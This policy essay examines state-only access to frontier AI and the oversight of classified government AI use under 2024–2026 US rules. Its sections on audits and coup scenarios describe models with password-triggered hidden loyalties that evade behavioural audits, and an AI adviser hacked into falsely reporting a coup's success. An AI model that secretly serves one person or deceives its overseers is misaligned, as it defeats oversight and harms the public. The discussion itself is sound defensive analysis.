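Governments without their own frontier models worry mainly that power will concentrate in the states that have them. *Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes two kinds of advantage a state might gain. One would let it subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence. The other, a "strategic monopoly", would leave rivals at its mercy. The paper predicts that rivals would sabotage a project that came close to a strategic monopoly, by hacking it or even attacking its data centres. In the early 1960s, the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. If the prediction is right, attempting a monopoly is dangerous even if the attempt fails.

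China's developers are currently only months behind, so Washington's lead gives it far more power over allies that buy American models than over its main rival, as the June 2026 order showed. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a working note from Forethought, a research organisation where Davidson is a fellow, raises the possibility that competitors soon catch up with whoever builds AGI first and governments cope well enough. Exclusive national access would then be less frightening and less valuable.

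Whether state-only access shifts power from citizens to the state depends on how the state uses the model at home. Bullock and colleagues describe the risk of "perfect enforcement", when monitoring becomes so cheap that officials can punish every small offence. In 2022 an American regulator had Tesla recall software that let cars roll through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do the same and the police seldom punish them, but software leaves a record. If a government could see and punish every rolling stop, it could also choose which drivers to punish.

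No public report shows that any of the government versions described so far has sifted Americans' data on a large scale. Even without such surveillance, state-only access deprives citizens of tools to defend themselves. A newspaper can now use public models to search thousands of released documents for signs of illegal surveillance, but if the agencies had a much stronger model, they would be better at hiding those signs than reporters would be at finding them.

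State-only access is already concentrating power in the executive branch. The Pentagon has the models, the contracts and the test results. Congress had to ask for the contracts, and neither Congress nor the courts are known to have Mythos. When Anthropic's case reached the D.C. Circuit, the judges had to rely largely on the Pentagon's own account of why it could not trust the model. Committee staff could not have run the withheld model to check officials' descriptions of it. A legislature with weaker tools than the agencies it oversees will question them less effectively. This imbalance arises even without bad intentions when only the executive has access.

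Power becomes concentrated within the executive branch when one agency has a model that others lack, as in April 2026, when the NSA had access to Mythos and CISA did not. An agency that alone knows about a software flaw can decide what to tell other agencies and even its political superiors. In the military version of Davidson and colleagues' coup scenario, a handful of officers cleared to use the strongest hacking tools break into the AI system that advises the rest of the armed forces and make it report that the coup has already succeeded. The scenario requires widespread reliance on one AI adviser, which the Pentagon does not have.

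An AI system can also centralise power inside a single agency. Bullock and colleagues describe a shift from offices where many officials use their own judgement to offices where software applies one set of rules to every case. Whoever sets the rules then decides thousands of cases at once. A benefits office with 500 caseworkers will treat some claimants unfairly, but a minister who wants to punish a particular region has to persuade the caseworkers. If software decides the claims, he has to persuade only the person who configures it.

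Remedies for one kind of concentration can worsen other problems. Giving the withheld model to ten agencies and a congressional committee would spread power within the government, but the additional users and copies would create more opportunities for theft. Giving the weights to an allied government would make it less dependent on Washington, but it might use them to watch its own citizens.

### Who would hold the model otherwise?

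Every model is at first available only to its developer, and it stays that way if the developer withholds it from both the public and the state. Anthropic, for example, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet by about March 2024 but did not release it until June. Davidson and colleagues are at least as worried about company executives as about politicians. A chief executive could demand a version without monitoring or refusals, arguing that it would save time, and few employees could prevent this. The state is the main outside body that could investigate, but without models of similar ability it would find it much harder to detect a hidden loyalty in a model or to tell whether the company was understating what its systems could do. Even people who distrust the state therefore have a reason to support some state access as a check on developers.

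Releasing the model to everyone would remove the exclusive lead. Davidson and colleagues accept that if everyone had the same capabilities, rival groups could keep each other in check and a small group would still find it hard to take over. But terrorists, criminals and governments that wanted to monitor their populations would have the model too. Release also would not make people equally powerful. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a country's power will depend on how many AI chips it has as well as on how good its models are. Even if a citizen with a laptop has the same weights as a state with a data centre, the state can run a million copies at once.

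The remaining option is to share a model with a mixed group, as Anthropic did when it gave software companies, banks and at least one intelligence agency access to Mythos. The developer picks the group, though, and may favor its commercial partners. The advantage is that no member can count on keeping a software flaw to itself, because the others have the same model and could find the flaw too.

The best arrangement probably differs by capability. Davidson and colleagues would restrict military research but have several government bodies oversee it, give hacking tools first to defenders of important systems, and share strategic advice widely. State-only access looks hardest to justify for strategic advice. A model that helps the president's party plan a campaign does less damage to democracy if the opposition can use it too, whereas a model that can design a pathogen becomes more dangerous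 as more people have it.

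## Who oversees classified use, and which safeguards have been proposed?

Several bodies can check how American agencies use AI on classified networks, but each sees only part of that use. Many of the rules they apply are presidential instructions that a later president can cancel, and Trump cancelled the main set in June 2026.

### What each overseer can see

| Overseer | What it can examine | What it is likely to miss |
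|---|---|---|
| Congressional committees | Briefings, contracts and other records they request or subpoena | Uses that nobody mentions to them |
| Inspectors general | Their own agency's staff and records, including secret ones | Matters that the agency's head closes to them on security grounds |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties to a case file | Uses that nobody knows enough about to challenge |
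| The Pentagon's testers | The model's answers to test prompts | What staff do with the model afterwards |
| CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre | Models that developers volunteer | Classified use |
| The developer | With OpenAI's set-up, by its own account, requests that its classifiers flag; with Claude Gov, nothing | Anything outside its own software |

Congress has the widest oversight powers. The law requires agencies to keep the congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", although a president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert actions to eight leaders. Committees can also subpoena documents and withhold money. But a committee that knows an agency has bought a model may not know whether analysts use it to translate intercepted messages or to choose whose messages to intercept.

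The majority party usually controls a committee's subpoenas, so in 2026 the administration's Democratic critics mostly wrote letters. Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers attacked an "ad-hoc" AI strategy in August while the White House and the companies worked on secret safety measures. In October, two Democratic senators asked officials how much the industry had influenced the unpublished framework for reviewing new models (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). A week earlier, the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, had joined AI executives at the White House and promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

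Inspectors general come closest to a full view of classified use. If an analyst used a model to track a former partner, the agency's inspector general could question the analyst and read any log the system had kept. But the defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining intelligence matters or operational plans, though Congress must then be told. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others.

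Courts can act only when somebody brings a case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers, journalists and campaigners who suspected the government of intercepting their messages could not sue, because they couldn't show that it had or soon would. Someone a model wrongly ranked as a security threat would have the same difficulty, since the ranking would be secret. Anthropic could sue partly because Hegseth had announced its designation publicly. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves some surveillance in secret, normally hears only from the government. It might approve the collection of messages without learning which model will sort them.

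The Pentagon's testers can work directly with the model, but they answer to a secretary who wants new models deployed within 30 days. In June 2026 Trump told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard testing methods by early October, which would make it easier for agencies to compare results. White House officials were to review the methods before publication.

### The testing centre that stopped publishing

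CAISI, which seems the natural civilian check, never had authority over classified use. When Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, its tasks were to make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified evaluations, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It could find that a new model helped novices make a pathogen, but it had no say over how the NSA used that model.

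The centre's public work also stopped in June 2026, when officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it not to publish its assessments while the government carried out Trump's order on testing models, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. This was partly a struggle over who would judge new models. Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. OpenAI defended the centre, while White House advisers such as David Sacks worried that strict testing by any agency would slow new releases.

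The centre still had no permanent head in November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. The government had hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Two former officials said that its staff had recently begun reporting informally to a White House office. One official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

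The move could bring the centre more money and influence, as its defenders hope, but it also makes the centre a poor judge of the government's own deployments. If its staff found that a model the Pentagon wanted gave unreliable advice, they would report this to the office of the president, who has ordered faster adoption.

### The rules and their exemptions

The budget office's civilian rules on federal use of AI, in memorandum M-25-21, do not cover national security systems, which include intelligence systems, weapons systems and anything that handles classified information. Article 2 of the EU's AI Act similarly excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. A company that also sells its model to the European public still has duties under the Act for that model, but those duties don't cover an army's use of its own version.

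Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) set out a separate policy for these systems in October 2024. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) turned that policy into rules, including a list of forbidden uses. Trump replaced both on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*. The table compares some of the old prohibitions with the new text.

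| Use of AI | October 2024 framework | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking people solely because they exercise constitutional rights | Forbidden | Forbidden if the surveillance is unauthorised or unlawful |
| Inferring religion or political identity from biometric data alone | Forbidden | No specific rule |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike | Forbidden without rigorous testing and trained human oversight | Only a general duty to test AI |
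| Issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output | Forbidden without a warning to readers | No specific rule |
| Carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons | A person must stay "in the loop" for critical actions | No specific rule |
| Building ideological bias into AI | Not on the list | Forbidden |

The change matters most where the law is permissive. For example, the 2024 list would have barred an analyst from using purchased location data to find out who had attended a protest if their attendance was her only reason. The new memorandum would require only that the search be lawful and authorised, and buying such data probably is lawful.

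The old framework also imposed duties on uses that it allowed but considered high-impact, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist. Before relying on AI for these, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its staff not to trust it too readily. The framework provided for waivers, gave nobody a right to sue and lasted less than two years.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, called the new commitments "lip service" in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). A White House fact sheet, quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies*, had already called civil liberties "non-negotiable". EPIC's criticism is stronger on the published text, because a ban on unlawful surveillance forbids only what the law already forbids.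 But the memorandum also required officials to write a new governance policy for national security systems by 3 September and to keep it close to the civilian rules where appropriate. That policy could restore some of the lost duties. A classified annex was due on the same day. Biden's memorandum also had one, and neither annex helps journalists or ordinary courts with oversight.

The Pentagon also had until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the 2023 version has no specific testing protocols for the newest AI, so an update could strengthen or relax the rules. The 2023 version may still matter for OpenAI's models because the company's contract refers to it by date.

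The most important sentence for developers in Trump's memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability to prevent use of" a system that American forces depend on, or to disable it, degrade it, or "materially modify" it "without Federal Government knowledge and approval". A classifier that blocks a request arguably prevents use of the system. OpenAI could answer that the knowledge and approval condition applies to the whole sentence, so classifiers that the Pentagon has accepted are allowed. If the government disagrees, the developer can no longer act as a check on a classified network. A company that repeatedly departs from the policy also risks losing its contracts, although an agency head can grant an exception for up to a year.

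State laws add little oversight. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model, which could include Claude Gov. But the Act lets companies remove information to protect national security, excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An agency could therefore probably avoid disclosure by requiring secrecy in the contract. Trump also signed an order in December 2025 that aims to block state regulation of AI.

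### What reaches the public

The Pentagon's July 2025 agreements became public 14 months after signing, heavily redacted, and only because The Intercept had sued with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Even then, outsiders could not be sure which version of OpenAI's contract was in force, because Biddle had received conflicting answers about it.

The government is also secretive about its reviews of new models. Officials briefed a handful of companies on the review framework in August and told them it would stay private, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The officials also planned a public event to promote it. Secrecy could weaken the scheme, because the reviews are voluntary and a company that missed the briefing may not volunteer for a process it knows nothing about. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market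 think tank, called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Objections therefore came from people who want less regulation as well as those who want more.

The White House didn't respond when Semafor asked for its reasons for the secrecy. Semafor's column *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the reviews mainly give the government an early look at new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private for both attack and defence. The column acknowledges that nobody approves medicines or tests cars in secret, and that hiding the process does not inspire confidence. Its argument justifies hiding the flaws that a model finds, and perhaps the test questions, but it doesn't explain why a company should not know which models the government reviews, who makes the decision or how to contest it.

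### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit listed the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump described the 308-word accord as "almost a constitution", according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. Under the accord, developers are to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor their own progress. The Associated Press reported that the text also provides for an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

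The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said it was "no substitute for hard law" and left the companies a lot of freedom. The external auditor is the most promising part, because an outsider with access to a company's records could find faults that its managers would prefer to ignore. Whether the audits work depends on who chooses the auditor and who reads the findings, and about a week after the ceremony the administration had not given details.

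The accord barely addresses classified use. It covers how companies build and monitor their models, and its known terms place no limits on the agencies that buy them. An auditor at Anthropic might examine how the company trained Claude Gov, but would need the government's permission to see what analysts asked it. The accord is also hard to reconcile with the June memorandum, because it calls for companies to supervise their models while the memorandum directs agencies to remove companies' power over the copies they buy.

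Trump's choice of Jay Clayton as AI coordinator raises a similar problem. Clayton is also the director of national intelligence, so a complaint about an intelligence agency's use of AI could end up with the official who oversees those agencies.

### Limits written into statute

The 2024 framework is a good argument for legislation because one sentence in a presidential memorandum cancelled it, whereas only Congress or a court can remove a statute. A statute would mainly address abuse that current law permits, such as sorting purchased data to find political opponents. Congress could start with the framework's list of forbidden uses and leave enforcement to inspectors general and courts.

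Careless wording could defeat such a law. The framework banned tracking people "based solely on" their exercise of their rights, so an agency could escape the ban by adding a second reason, such as a protester's having a relative abroad. A ban on tracking people "mainly" for that exercise would be harder to evade. Secret interpretation could also weaken the law. After 2001 Congress let the government demand business records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation, and the surveillance court secretly accepted that this covered records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. The public learned of this in 2013 from documents Edward Snowden leaked. A new law could require agencies to publish any interpretation that widens what they may do.

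Requiring notice is a milder approach. ETO AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists a provision that requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and its expected length, and it can include a classified annex. Congress would learn when the Pentagon makes an exception, though possibly after the weapon has been used. The Pentagon also writes the directive itself, so it could avoid these notices for a type of weapon by changing the directive to no longer require a waiver.

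### Cleared evaluators and tamper-resistant logs

Independent evaluators with security clearances could give the government version of a model the same tests as its public counterpart and compare the results. This would show whether Claude Gov still refuses to help with a biological weapon, and how often a model that commanders consult gives different answers to the same question. The 2024 framework included a weaker version of this safeguard. It required someone "not directly involved in the system's development" to evaluate each high-impact use, but that person could be an official of the same agency.

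CAISI is no longer independent enough to evaluate models on classified networks. The Government Accountability Office might be suitable because it works for Congress and has audited military AI projects, but it would have to hire specialists. The agencies using the models would still control the networks and could delay the evaluators or show them a different model from the one in use. A president could also disable an evaluator inside the executive branch by dismissing its members. In January 2025, Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews counter-terrorism surveillance, leaving it with too few members to act.

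Logs record what people did with a model, which tests of its abilities do not show. An ordinary log is weak evidence because the agency that keeps it can edit it. A tamper-resistant log makes edits detectable by using the kind of short code that Anthropic used to prove what it knew about software flaws. The system computes a code for each entry from its contents and the previous code, so changing an old entry changes every later code. If the agency sends the latest code to a court each night, an inspector can later recompute the codes and check whether they match the ones the court received, without the court learning anything about the entries.

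A tamper-evident log would address secret misuse by officials and help investigators after a mistaken strike. The agency would run the log and send a code each night for a court to keep, and Congress or an inspector general could open the entries when they had a reason. Someone could still alter an entry before that night's code went out, or do the forbidden work on a system without a log. The chain of codes would reveal a mass deletion but could not recover the lost entries. The log would also be valuable to a foreign spy because it would contain every question American analysts had asked.

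Random checks of the log would find few violations. If one request in 10,000 broke the rules, an inspector who read 5,000 at random would have only a 39% chance of seeing a violation, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Searches that follow a complaint would work much better. For example, an inspector could find every request that mentioned a particular journalist's phone number and ask who made each one and why.

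### Equal access for oversight bodies

Giving Congress, the courts and inspectors general the same models as the agencies would reduce the concentration of power in the executive branch. Committee staff could then check, for instance, whether a model really refuses too often to be useful. Some of the necessary infrastructure may already exist, because the June memorandum told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to start sharing models across their networks by early October.

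Congress would need to run its own copy of the model, or at least keep its questions private. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that agency staff had improperly accessed computers that Senate investigators were using to study the agency's interrogation programme. If a committee used a model on the CIA's servers, the agency could see which subjects interested the investigators. A separate copy would avoid this but create another copy that could be stolen. The executive could also undermine the safeguard by giving Congress an older model and claiming it was equal to its own.

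### Audits for hidden loyalties

Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, since some of their scenarios for AI-enabled coups involve models that secretly serve one person. An auditor could give a model pairs of requests that differ only in who benefits. For example, the auditor might ask it to look for irregularities in the defence secretary's expenses, and then in his deputy's. A consistent difference in the model's effort would be suspicious.

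A model with a hidden loyalty that only a password activates would pass this test. There are about 218 trillion possible passwords of eight letters and digits, and trying them all at 1,000 a second would take almost 7,000 years. Auditors therefore need the training data and the record of who changed the model, where an instruction to recognise a password would be easier to find. The developer holds most of that material, and the agency holds whatever it added on classified subjects. Neither should run the audit alone, since the head of either could be the person the model serves. A joint team from several agencies, or one that reports to Congress, would be harder to corrupt.

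The June memorandum addresses one side of this problem by guarding against a supplier that keeps control of its model. It also requires models to be "steerable", meaning someone can shape their internal behaviour to pursue chosen objectives. It defines the chain of command as serving a lawful objective, but it includes no test of whether a model would obey an official who set an unlawful objective.

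### Public summaries of tests

Developers publish test results for public models, and a shorter version for government models would let outsiders check some of the claims that nobody can now verify. It could give the share of biological-weapons requests the model refused, its error rate on military questions and the number of failures testers found, without printing any questions. EdgeRunner's results for 31 public models fit in one table and would reveal very little to an enemy. The 2024 framework made a similar division for another purpose. Departments had to publish the categories of risky AI use they added but could put sensitive details in a classified annex.

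The developer could write the summary and an independent evaluator could confirm it. This would put pressure on a company that had weakened more refusals than its customer needed. Agencies could still make the summary useless by classifying every figure, or the company could report only the tests its model had passed. A law could prevent such selective reporting by fixing the list of tests in advance. Publishing a weakness might help an enemy, for example by showing that a model often misreads satellite images, but evaluators could give such results to Congress and leave them out of the public version.

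### Expiry dates on restricted access

A restriction that protects the public for a few months could turn into a lasting privilege for the agencies that have the model. Trump's order doesn't limit how long the public can be made to wait. An expiry date would force officials to justify each extension. For hacking ability, a six-month limit would roughly match the time open models have taken to catch up. Biological capabilities would need a longer period or a different rule, since an automatic release could do permanent harm.

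Congress could set the period, and a court or a committee could hear requests to extend it. Renewal might become routine. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad, has had an expiry date since 2008, and Congress renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The debates led to some changes in the law, so the deadlines were useful even though Congress kept the power.

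Setting a separate expiry date for each model's restriction would also leave a permanent gap between agencies and everyone else. If developers produced a stronger model every three months and agencies had each one to themselves for six, the agencies would always be two models ahead, even though every restriction expired on time. A rule meant to limit the state's advantage would have to limit the gap, for instance by letting agencies keep only one unreleased model at a time.
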